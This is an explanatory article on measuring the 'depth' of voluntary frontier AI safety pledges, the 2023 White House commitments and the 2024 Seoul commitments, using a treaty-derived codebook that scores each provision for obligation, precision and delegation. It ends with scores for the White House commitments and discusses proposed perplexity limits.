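# Measuring the depth of voluntary frontier AI commitments

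## What are the pledges, and what does it mean to call one deep?

Voluntary frontier AI commitments are public safety promises that developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models have made to governments. The two main pledges are the commitments that the White House secured in 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. No law required the companies to make these promises, and neither pledge sets a penalty for breaking it.

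The depth of a pledge is how far it requires a company to depart from what it would have done otherwise. A company can keep a pledge in full and change nothing if the pledge covers only what the company already meant to do. The idea comes from research on international treaties, where political scientists in the 1990s disagreed over whether it was good news that states seemed to keep most of their promises.

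### Who signed what

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July, seven US companies agreed to eight commitments (WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards*, 2023). Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple signed the following summer (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

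The signatories promised to test new models for dangerous abilities with help from outside experts, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, research societal risks such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

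The seven companies that signed in July and the eight that signed in September agreed to slightly different texts. The July version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applied its promises about particular models only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied them to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. Under the July wording, a company well behind the leaders could have released one new model after another without any of them falling within the pledge.

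The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, obtained the other pledge. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework is the company's own policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. It must set thresholds beyond which the company would consider a risk intolerable, and set out what the company will do if a model reaches one, up to not developing or deploying the model at all.

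Sixteen companies signed on the summit's opening day (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Four more joined just before the French summit (MLex, 2025).

| Date | Pledge | Companies that joined |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 12 September 2023 | White House | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability |
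| 26 July 2024 | White House | Apple |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul | Already in the White House pledge: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. New: G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |
| 7 February 2025 | Seoul | 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

Ten companies are on both lists, and for them part of the Seoul pledge was a repetition. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which includes a paragraph that lists the eight White House subjects again as "current best practices".

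### Which of them remain in force

On the plainest reading, both pledges are in force, though no one can enforce them. The Biden administration meant its pledge to give way to law. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden called the commitments "a promising step" and said that managing the risks would take new laws. The companies accordingly said they intended the pledge to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force.

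Congress has not passed such a law and was still at an impasse in September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But nobody specified whose regulations count or who decides that they are in place, so a signatory could argue that a European or state law has already released it from its pledge.

The administration that asked for the pledge has left office, and the text is on an archived website. In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported, citing the watchdog group the Midas Project, that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its site. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company still intended to honour them.

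The Seoul pledge has no end date. The UK government keeps the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), online and has not changed it since the four late signatories joined. The deadline for publishing a framework has passed, but the other promises continue, although a signatory may change its approach if it explains the change publicly.

Developers have since added to these pledges. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, all of them Seoul signatories, agreed with President Trump on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan for internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball noted that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. It covers a narrower subject than the 2023 commitments, so it is hard to read as a replacement for them. LaCasse reported in *UK secures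 latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in December several developers signed ten further principles, named after Dumfries House in Scotland.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had not published the voluntary framework for government review of frontier models agreed in August 2026. Outsiders cannot measure the depth of a pledge without reading it. The pledges of 2023 and 2024 are much better suited to measuring depth because they have public wording and a record of several years.

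### Why a good record can mislead

The obvious test of a pledge, whether the companies kept it, can be misleading. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explained why with a story about school orchestras.

Suppose a school board member has backed cuts to music teaching, and a music teacher warns that the cuts will ruin the orchestras. To check, the board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing, and counts the mistakes. Orchestras in both districts make about the same small number. Since her own district's orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, she concludes that rehearsals do nothing except enrich music teachers. But an orchestra short of rehearsal time can avoid embarrassment by playing easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky. Until she allows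 for the difficulty of the pieces, she can learn very little about the cuts from her count.

States choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect to break. A high rate of compliance therefore does not show, on its own, whether states keep their word whatever they have promised or promise only what is easy.

The companies that signed AI pledges were at least as free to choose, since they could decline to sign and may have had some say in the contents. According to the White House, the companies asked for a follow-up meeting on cybersecurity after the talks of May 2023, and the July commitments included cybersecurity for model weights. This is weak evidence that the companies influenced the drafting, but it is enough to make the board member's mistake a real possibility.

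Depth corresponds to musical difficulty. Downs and colleagues wrote that the term would ideally refer to the share of the benefits of perfect cooperation, in some area of policy, that an agreement captures. Because hardly anyone can say what an ideal treaty would achieve, they chose a more practical definition: how much an agreement requires states to change their behaviour, compared with how they would have acted if it did not exist. For a pollution treaty, that means the reduction it requires relative to an estimate of how much states would have polluted without it. Downs and colleagues admitted that any such estimate is crude.

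Under the practical definition, depth describes what a pledge requires, so a company may sign a deep pledge and then break it. Depth is also different from benefit. A developer that promised to run every safety test ten times would depart far from its plans but might make nobody safer, while a shallow promise can still be useful if it stops a company from quietly dropping a good practice later.

Depth also varies by signatory. In the UK government's announcement of the Seoul pledge, an OpenAI executive welcomed it as a way to spread practices like the framework OpenAI had adopted the year before. A company that already had a framework could keep the promise to publish one with little extra work, while a signatory without one had to write it.

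### Two ways to read a compliance score

Downs and colleagues argued against what they called the managerial school, whose best-known members were the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes. The school started from the finding that states generally comply with their agreements and that enforcement has had little to do with it. In this view, when states do fall short, it is usually because the agreement was ambiguous, they lacked the capacity to carry it out, or social and economic conditions changed beyond their control, and rarely because they are cheating.

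Managerialists therefore recommended better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They thought punishment was burdensome and often useless, and they worried that retaliating over a minor breach could set off a long exchange of reprisals.

Downs and colleagues defended the enforcement view, which holds that compliance looks good because most treaties ask for only modest changes. A state that gains almost nothing by cheating needs almost no deterrent. Deeper agreements are more tempting to break, so they need stronger punishments to deter cheating, as the three showed with a model of tariff cuts. They accepted shallow agreements as such but objected to drawing conclusions about deep agreements from shallow ones, since there was "precious little evidence" that states would go much further without better enforcement.

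Suppose an auditor finds that an AI company kept nine of the ten provisions (separately checkable promises) in a pledge. A managerialist would count the nine as a success and check whether vague wording or an understaffed team explains the tenth. Someone persuaded by Downs and colleagues would ask how much the nine required the company to change. If the company was already doing those nine things, the 90 percent score reflects which provisions were on the list and is little evidence of the company's willingness to change its behavior. The broken provision may even be the most informative of the ten, because it may be the only one that required a change.

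This dispute can be partly tested, but only by scoring depth as well as compliance. None of these pledges sets a penalty, so if the enforcement view is right, companies should keep the provisions that require little of them and neglect the demanding ones. If the managerial view is right, failures should be concentrated where the wording is unclear or the company is small, regardless of how demanding the provision is. With a few dozen signatories, the results could only be suggestive.

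The argument was made about states, so applying it to companies calls for some caution. Downs and colleagues limited their claim to agreements that restrain collectively harmful behaviour, where each party gains by cheating while the others comply. The Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model fits well, since a developer that keeps the promise loses ground to a rival that does not. The White House promise to build AI for society's greatest challenges does not fit, because developers have commercial reasons to do such work even without a pledge. The enforcement argument therefore applies strongly to some provisions and barely applies to others, which is one reason to score them separately.

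### Legal form is something else

The standard account of what makes a commitment law-like does not support treating binding promises as deep and voluntary ones as shallow. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes legalization, the degree to which a commitment resembles law, in terms of three properties: obligation (whether the rule binds), precision (whether it defines the required conduct unambiguously) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it). Each can be high or low independently of the others.

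They deliberately excluded how demanding a rule is from their definition of legalization. They pointed out that a conference declaration with no legal force could have exactly the same content as a binding treaty and still be a very different instrument. Legalization is meant to capture only that difference. They also left out compliance, because including it would make it impossible to ask whether legalization improves compliance. Similarly, if a binding form counted as depth by definition, nobody could find out whether binding promises are more demanding.

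The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer shows that a government can ratify a binding treaty and change little at home. The convention imposed legal obligations, but Abbott and colleagues observe that it expressed most of its substantive commitments in general terms, even as exhortations, with no independent body to back them. The Montreal Protocol added precise and detailed rules two years later.

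The Seoul pledge includes a non-binding promise that could be very expensive to keep. Signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. A developer that applied this clause to a finished model would have to shelve a product on which it had spent heavily, while its competitors went on selling theirs. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, so a company that sets them high enough may never have to shelve anything.

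The wording of a pledge still affects its depth, mostly by limiting it. A company can satisfy a vague provision by meeting its least demanding interpretation, so the provision effectively requires no more than that. Precise wording doesn't ensure depth, because a company can describe exactly what it already does and promise to continue.

That leaves five things to measure, provision by provision, each on a scale from 0 (absent) to 4 (strongest):

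- Obligation: how strongly the provision binds, both in law and in its choice of words ("will" against "should").
- Precision: how narrowly it defines the conduct it requires.
- Delegation: how much authority a third party has to interpret, monitor or enforce it.
- Effective cost: what the promised conduct costs the company beyond its baseline, which is an estimate of what it would have done had it made no pledge.
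- Verifiability: how well someone outside the company can establish whether the company kept the promise.

Effective cost is the closest of the five measures to depth, but it is also the hardest to estimate because it depends on plans that companies rarely publish. A close reading of the text is nearly enough to assess obligation, precision and delegation.

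## How can the wording of a pledge be scored?

Scoring wording consistently requires a codebook, a set of written instructions clear enough that two people working separately will usually give the same sentence the same score. Abbott and colleagues provide most of the material for one in four ranked lists of indicators, one for obligation, one for precision and two for delegation. Each list runs from the strongest form in international law to the weakest.

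They did not present the lists as a finished instrument, and they doubted that anyone could fully measure the three dimensions. They also noted that the scholar John King Gamble had used a four-point scale of "concreteness" in 1985 without describing what the four points meant. Anyone who sees a 3 on such a scale cannot check it. Each score therefore needs an anchor, a short phrase describing the wording that earns it.

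### The scales

The list for obligation has six levels. The highest is an unconditional duty in a text clearly meant to create law, such as the rule in the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations that a mission's archives are inviolable at all times and in all places. The next four, in descending order, are treaties that states expect one another to drop if circumstances change; duties with reservations, conditions or escape clauses; exhortations; and recommendations from bodies with no power to make law. The lowest level is for texts that expressly deny any legal intent, such as the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security.

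This list combines two measures, whether a promise is legally binding and how firmly its wording commits whoever makes it. This causes little trouble for treaties, because agreements between states are normally binding unless the parties indicate otherwise, so much of the variation lies in the wording. But voluntary company pledges all fall on the two lowest levels, and "We will test every model before release" would get the same score as "we hope to explore testing".

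Obligation therefore needs two scores here. Legal force records whether anyone could enforce the provision. Force of wording records how firmly the sentence commits the company, whether or not it is legally binding. The conditions, escape clauses and exhortations in the middle of the original list move to the second scale, where they can distinguish company promises from one another.

The list for precision has five levels, so it fits a 0-to-4 scale unchanged. The two lists for delegation have seven and eight levels, so the table merges neighbouring ones.

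| Score | Legal force | Force of wording | Precision | Delegation: disputes | Delegation: rules and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Binds in law without conditions | "Will", with no condition or exception | Leaves only narrow questions of interpretation | A court with general jurisdiction decides, and private parties can sue | An outside body makes binding rules and enforces them |
| 3 | Binds in law, with reservations or escape clauses | "Will", with a condition or exception that an outsider can judge | Leaves substantial but limited questions | A court with limited jurisdiction or a binding arbitrator decides | An outside body makes binding rules, but the company can opt out |
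| 2 | Does not bind, but a specific law gives it some effect | "Will", but the company judges the condition or exception | Leaves broad areas of discretion | An arbitrator gives a non-binding ruling | An outside body sets common standards, or monitors and publishes |
| 1 | Voluntary; only general law could reach it | "Should", "aim to", "work towards" | Has meaning only once applied to a specific case | A mediator or standing forum helps the sides to agree | An outside body recommends, or monitors in confidence |
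| 0 | Expressly denies legal effect | A belief, a hope or a permission ("may") | Nobody could tell whether conduct complies | The company and its critics argue it out | Outsiders can only discuss |

Two anchors for legal force differ from the original. A score of 2 is for promises that are not binding but that a specific law takes into account, for example when a regulator accepts a kept promise as evidence that the company has obeyed a statute. The scale omits the treaty that everyone expects to lapse, because a coder cannot find an unspoken expectation in a text.

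Moral language does not raise the score for legal force. Abbott and colleagues treat legal obligations as different in kind from those that rest on morality alone, so the September 2026 joint commitment scores at most 1, even though President Trump described it as "morally binding".

Delegation has two columns because outsiders can hold different kinds of authority over a promise. In *The Concept of International Delegation*, Bradley and Kelley (2008) distinguished eight kinds that states grant to international bodies, including adjudicating, regulating, monitoring and giving advice. They warned that arguments about one kind may not apply to another, and noted that the extent of a delegation depends on how independent the outside body is. Independence matters a great deal for company pledges, since a developer may choose and pay its own auditor. A sensible rule is to give credit only for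 authority that the company cannot withdraw at will. Where a single delegation score is convenient, the higher of the two columns will do, because either kind of authority gives outsiders some power over the company.

Low precision matters more when delegation is also low. Legal systems often use loose standards on purpose. A ban on reckless driving works well enough because courts decide case by case what counts as reckless, and American antitrust law developed in much the same way from the Sherman Act's broad prohibition on conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Abbott and colleagues observed that where no court or agency has that role, the actors a vague norm is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. If a pledge scores 1 for precision and 0 for delegation, then, the company decides what it promised.

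Bradley and Kelley add that high precision can be a sign of low delegation. Abbott and colleagues give the example of the 1998 Rome conference on the International Criminal Court, where the United States asked for exact definitions of each offence because it wanted to leave the court little room for judgment.

Coders can test the scales on international agreements before applying them to AI pledges. Abbott and colleagues rated the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property strong on all three dimensions. They rated the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere as binding and quite precise, with almost no delegation, and the Helsinki Final Act as non-binding and moderately precise, with little delegation. If coders cannot reproduce that pattern, the scales' anchors need to be revised.

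### From a text to a set of scores

A coder first divides the pledge into provisions. If a company could keep one part of a sentence and break another, the sentence contains at least two provisions. An invented pledge might read, "We will test each new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release, involving outside experts where appropriate, and will publish a summary of the results." A company could run the tests without involving outside experts or publishing a summary, so this sentence contains three provisions.

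| Provision | Legal force | Force of wording | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test each new frontier model before release | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Involve outside experts where appropriate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Publish a summary of the results | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The first provision commits the company firmly but lets it choose which capabilities count as dangerous and how thoroughly to test for them. The third leaves fewer questions open, mainly how long the summary must be and when it is due. Delegation is 0 even for the second provision, because the outside experts help with the testing but the sentence gives them no authority to judge whether the company has kept its word.

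Preambles and definitions can change the score of the provisions they govern, but they are not provisions themselves. For example, the July 2023 White House text limited several promises to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. A coder should score each of those promises as if it contained that limit, and the score should reflect that the meaning of "more powerful overall" is unclear. Examples that follow "such as" count separately only if the text requires all of them.

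Coders should settle the list of provisions before anyone scores them. Otherwise, a promise spelled out in six clauses will count six times in any average, and a coder who already has a view of the pledge could split it in whichever way supports that view.

Hedges need a rule too, because a coder can easily penalize the same word under both force of wording and precision. In "we will share findings as appropriate", the hedge affects whether the company has to act, so it lowers force of wording. In "we will adopt appropriate safeguards", the company must adopt something, but the hedge leaves open what, so it lowers precision. When several anchors for force of wording fit one provision, the lowest applies. "We aim to share findings as appropriate" therefore scores 1 because of the verb "aim", regardless of who decides what is appropriate.

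International agreements contain most of the hedges a coder is likely to meet. The articles of the International Monetary Fund require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies and to "seek to promote" stability, which would score 1. Under the climate convention, governments should act after considering their own national priorities and circumstances. Since each government judges those for itself, that condition would lower the score of a firm verb to 2.

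The anchors for 2 and 3 differ only in who judges the exception. Two treaties that Abbott and colleagues discuss show why that difference deserves a point. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict certain rights when this is "necessary in a democratic society", but a court supervises how they use the exception. The 1963 test ban treaty has a self-judging clause, one whose trigger or exception the bound party decides for itself. It lets a state withdraw if that state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

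A self-judging clause can also restrict the party that relies on it. The drafters of the test ban included one partly to limit what might otherwise have looked like an unconditional right to leave. A company can abandon a voluntary pledge at any time, so a clause that lets it change course only after publicly explaining why adds a duty it would not otherwise have. Coders should therefore score the duty to explain as a separate provision, while still marking down the promise that the clause qualifies.

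Two coders should then score every provision independently, ideally before they look at how well the companies performed, because knowing that a company broke a pledge can make the wording seem clearer than it was. The simplest check is the share of scores on which they agree, but this can overstate how reliable the scoring is. Two coders who each give 90 percent of provisions a 0 for delegation and the rest a 1 would agree 82 percent of the time even if they assigned those scores at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the coders agree on 90 percent of provisions, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Weighted kappa suits a five-point scale better because it treats a one-point gap as a smaller error than a three-point gap.

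The coders can then discuss their differences and settle on a final score, but they should publish how closely they agreed before the discussion. If two careful readers cannot agree on what a provision requires, the provision is probably not very precise.

### How a voluntary pledge can gain legal force

A company that breaks a pledge with a legal force score of 1 may still be liable under general law. In the United States, the most obvious route is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which can act against unfair or deceptive commercial practices. It can act on a company's statement even if no statute required the company to make it. The FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and obtained a binding order in 2012. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

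Some AI pledges would support a deception case better than others, because the case depends on whether a statement is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Few people choose a chatbot because its developer promised the White House to protect its model weights. A claim on a product page that outside experts had tested the model would be a better basis for a case, even if it only repeated a pledge.

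US securities law prohibits companies from misleading investors about material facts, so a company that described its safety commitments in a share offering while ignoring them could face a claim. Investors who sue for fraud must also show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. Courts often dismiss claims over general statements of good intentions, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. A promise to run a test before every release therefore exposes a company to more legal risk than a promise to "prioritize safety", because it is easier to prove false.

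California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property, and they can ask a court to order a company to stop the practice. In November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws on unfair business practices, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. A ruling could show how much weight a court gives to executives' public statements, but it might not decide whether breaking a pledge is an unfair practice.

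A pledge can also become binding by agreement. The World Bank writes its own policies on environmental assessment and the treatment of indigenous peoples, and Abbott and colleagues note that these become legally binding when the bank includes them in a loan agreement. A government that buys AI services could likewise copy a supplier's pledge into its contract. The pledge would then bind that supplier for the length of the contract, even though its wording hadn't changed.

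Abbott and colleagues also describe a slower process, in which non-binding declarations shape what states do and expect of each other and eventually lead to customary law or firmer agreements. The nearest equivalent for companies is probably negligence law, where a court may consider the industry's usual practice when deciding what a careful developer would have done.

None of these routes justifies a higher score in advance. They depend on facts outside the text, such as where a company repeated its promise and who relied on it, and could in principle apply to almost any public statement. A coder should score a provision above 1 only when a contract, statute, regulator or court has given it effect.

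### When a precise rule asks for little

Abbott and colleagues illustrate the difference between precision and depth with two road signs, an example they credit to the legal scholar Fred Schauer. Suppose drivers on a road normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 is precise but slows nobody down. A "drive slowly" sign is vague, but if drivers take it to mean 10 miles per hour below their usual speed, they will slow to 40.

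The example works only if drivers read the vague sign in good faith. Abbott and colleagues thought that general wording usually lets people interpret a rule in their own interest, unless someone else has the authority to interpret it. They also pointed out that drafters can use precise language to write exceptions and loopholes. Precision is therefore a measure of how much room a company has to reinterpret its promise. To judge whether the promise would constrain the company, a reader also needs to know what the company was already doing.

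In November 2026 AI developers began arguing about an actual speed limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A language model reads text in small chunks called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens, log-perplexity is the average penalty for poor predictions:

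log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability the model gave to each actual token)

Lower values are better. In natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, so the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki suggested "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity is a precise metric, but he left the limit itself open. He forecast new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but did not propose that range as a limit. He also left the other measurements open and gave only an example of the milestone. If companies signed the proposal as it stands, the provision would score about 2 for precision, because the score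 should reflect how precisely the limit is defined, not how precise the metric is.

Even the metric is less exact for comparing models between companies than within one. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total penalty of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their log-perplexities are 0.69 and 0.50. Developers could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead. They would also need a shared test text, since OpenAI's published figures come from its own codebase.

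Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and called perplexity an excellent research tool, but argued that as a limit it misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Kaplan argued that a limit on pretraining would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

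Lorica (2026) provides good evidence that this second stage matters. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss (log-perplexity). GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and Lorica attributed much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity, using data from reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52 percent as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautioned that it might not hold, especially if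 developers under a cap put all their effort into the methods still allowed. Even so, a pledge that cut the pace by nearly half would be far deeper than most voluntary pledges.

The same limit can also be trivial or severe depending on when developers adopt it, and the wording won't show which. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If a limit were set 0.02 (the width of Pachocki's window) below a company's best model, it would take about eleven months to bind at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

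Vaguer wording would not obviously do better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agreed that developers could game a perplexity limit. They gave the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it is. But they judged the limit harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case (an argument that a model is safe enough to use), because the limit at least involves a concrete number. They thought a simple perplexity limit would be good, though worse than other ways of pacing development.

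That seems the right way to use the precision score. A precise provision lets outsiders catch a company that breaks it, which matters a good deal because no court or regulator interprets AI pledges.

### The case against scoring text

A more basic objection is that the force of a commitment shouldn't be judged by its formal wording. In *Alternatives to "Legalization"*, Finnemore and Toope (2001) argued that law is a broad social phenomenon, rooted in a society's practices and beliefs, and that formal treaties are only part of it. Custom and the implicit rules that develop around explicit ones also bind states. They called a definition limited to obligation, precision and delegation "unnecessarily narrow", and wanted researchers to ask whether people regard a rule as legitimate, whether it fits existing practice, and whether those it governs took part in making it.

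Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues, who edited the journal issue in which the definition appeared, said in *Introduction* that they did not regard legalization as a superior form of institution. In their *Response to Finnemore and Toope* (2001), they added that the critics had offered no alternative concept that was both coherent and as broad as the critics wanted.

The reply is somewhat persuasive for anyone building a codebook, because two coders can agree on whether a sentence says "will" or "should" far more easily than on whether an industry regards a promise as legitimate. But one criticism the editors listed, that they had no theory of what creates a sense of obligation, is more serious for company pledges than for treaties. When a pledge scores 1 for legal force, whatever holds the company to its word must be mostly social: its reputation, its staff's expectations, and what its rivals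 do. Force of wording measures how firm a promise sounds, which may be a poor guide to how strongly the company feels bound by it.

Adding legitimacy and fit with practice to the scores would create a different problem. Finnemore and Toope would expect a rule to carry more weight if companies helped to write it and it matches what they already do, but both facts are also reasons to suspect that the rule is shallow. Developers could feel strongly bound by a pledge they drafted around their existing habits, even if it required almost no change. A single score that rewarded legitimacy and fit would therefore hide how much change a pledge requires, which a measure of depth is supposed to show.

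## How do the 2023 White House commitments score on wording?

The White House published the 2023 commitments as both a fact sheet and a longer full text. Coders need the full text, because the fact sheet can make a promise sound firmer than it is. In the September 2023 fact sheet, companies commit to testing their AI systems "before their release". In the full text, they commit to developing a testing regime for major releases of certain models, with no requirement for when the tests must happen. In the fact sheet, companies also promise to let users know when content is AI-generated. The full promise covers only audio and visual material, as Ee and O’Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, so a company could leave AI-written text unmarked.

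The table scores the July 2023 text and counts "commit to" and "agree to" as "will". The scores are this reference's reading, and no second coder has checked them, so a one-point gap between two rows means little. Most commitments contain several provisions, but each row scores only the central promise. By contrast, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Every row scores 1 for legal force because the companies called the promises voluntary but did not expressly deny that they had legal effect.

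| Commitment | Decisive phrase | Force of wording | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | "for all major public releases of new models within scope" | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Information sharing | "Work toward information sharing" | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Model weight security | "an appropriately secure environment" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | 3 | 2 | 0 |
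| Marking of AI-made content | "introduced after the watermarking system is developed" | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Public reporting | "publish reports for all new significant model public releases" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Societal risk research | "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Use of AI for major social problems | "agree to support research and development" | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Five of the commitments apply only to models "within scope", which in July meant models more powerful than the industry frontier. Outsiders can roughly judge from published test results whether a released model meets that condition, so the limit alone lowers a promise's score from 4 to 3.

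The only promise to score 4 for force is also one of the vaguest. Companies agree unconditionally to support research on AI for problems like climate change, but a single small grant would satisfy the promise.

For information sharing, the score depends on which sentence a coder picks. Companies firmly commit to establish or join a forum on safety standards, which would score 4 for force. The wording on the sharing itself is weaker, since companies only "work toward" it and the forum "can" facilitate it. The forum is also the closest the pledge comes to delegation, but it scores 0 there because the companies may set it up themselves and any of them can leave. A more generous coder might give it a 1.

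The marking commitment is fairly precise. It specifies the media, the methods (watermarks, or provenance data recording where a file came from) and what the mark should identify. But it covers only systems introduced after a company has developed its watermark, so a company that develops its watermark slowly also delays its duty to apply it.

Companies can keep the promise on third-party reporting either by setting up bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty program. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, argued in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". Wang and colleagues scored the two options as separate indicators and expected companies to do both. Adobe got half marks because it had added its AI systems to an existing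 program but hadn't started a new one, although it had arguably kept the promise in full, since the wording requires only one of the two.

### Three commitments in detail

**Public reporting** has the most definite content. Companies promise to report a model's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses, and to discuss societal risks such as bias. A reader can check whether a report covers each subject. The wording leaves only limited questions open, such as which releases are "significant", how soon after a release the report is due, and how much detail is enough. The commitment therefore scores 3 for precision.

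The full text then lists what the reports "should include". Only this list mentions the safety evaluations the company ran and the results of adversarial testing to decide whether the model was fit to release. On the scale for force, "should" scores 1. For tests of dangerous capabilities, companies need disclose only what is "responsible to publicly disclose", and they judge that themselves. A company could therefore publish a long report on its model's strengths and weaknesses, omit its most worrying test results, and still keep the firm part of the promise. A stricter coder might argue that the list defines the reports that companies have committed to publish, which would make every item on it binding.

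**Model weight security** applies specifically to the weights of unreleased models. Companies must limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a program to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a secure environment. The access limit is reasonably precise. The insider threat program must be "robust" and consistent with how the company protects its most valuable trade secrets. Because this standard depends on the company's own practices, a company that protects its trade secrets poorly could meet it while protecting its weights poorly.

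The environment need only be "appropriately secure", and the text doesn't specify against what kind of attacker. A system that stops a disgruntled employee may not stop a foreign intelligence service. Ee and O'Brien noted that senior US officials had already warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models, so the drafters could have specified the threat. They also noted that the pledge gives no guidance on when a company should release weights deliberately, so a developer could guard its weights carefully and then post them online for anyone to download.

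The commitment scores only 2 for force, despite the firm verb "will", because the scope clause leaves the company to judge for itself whether the promise applies. Anyone can compare a released model with its rivals, but only the company knows how powerful an unreleased one is.

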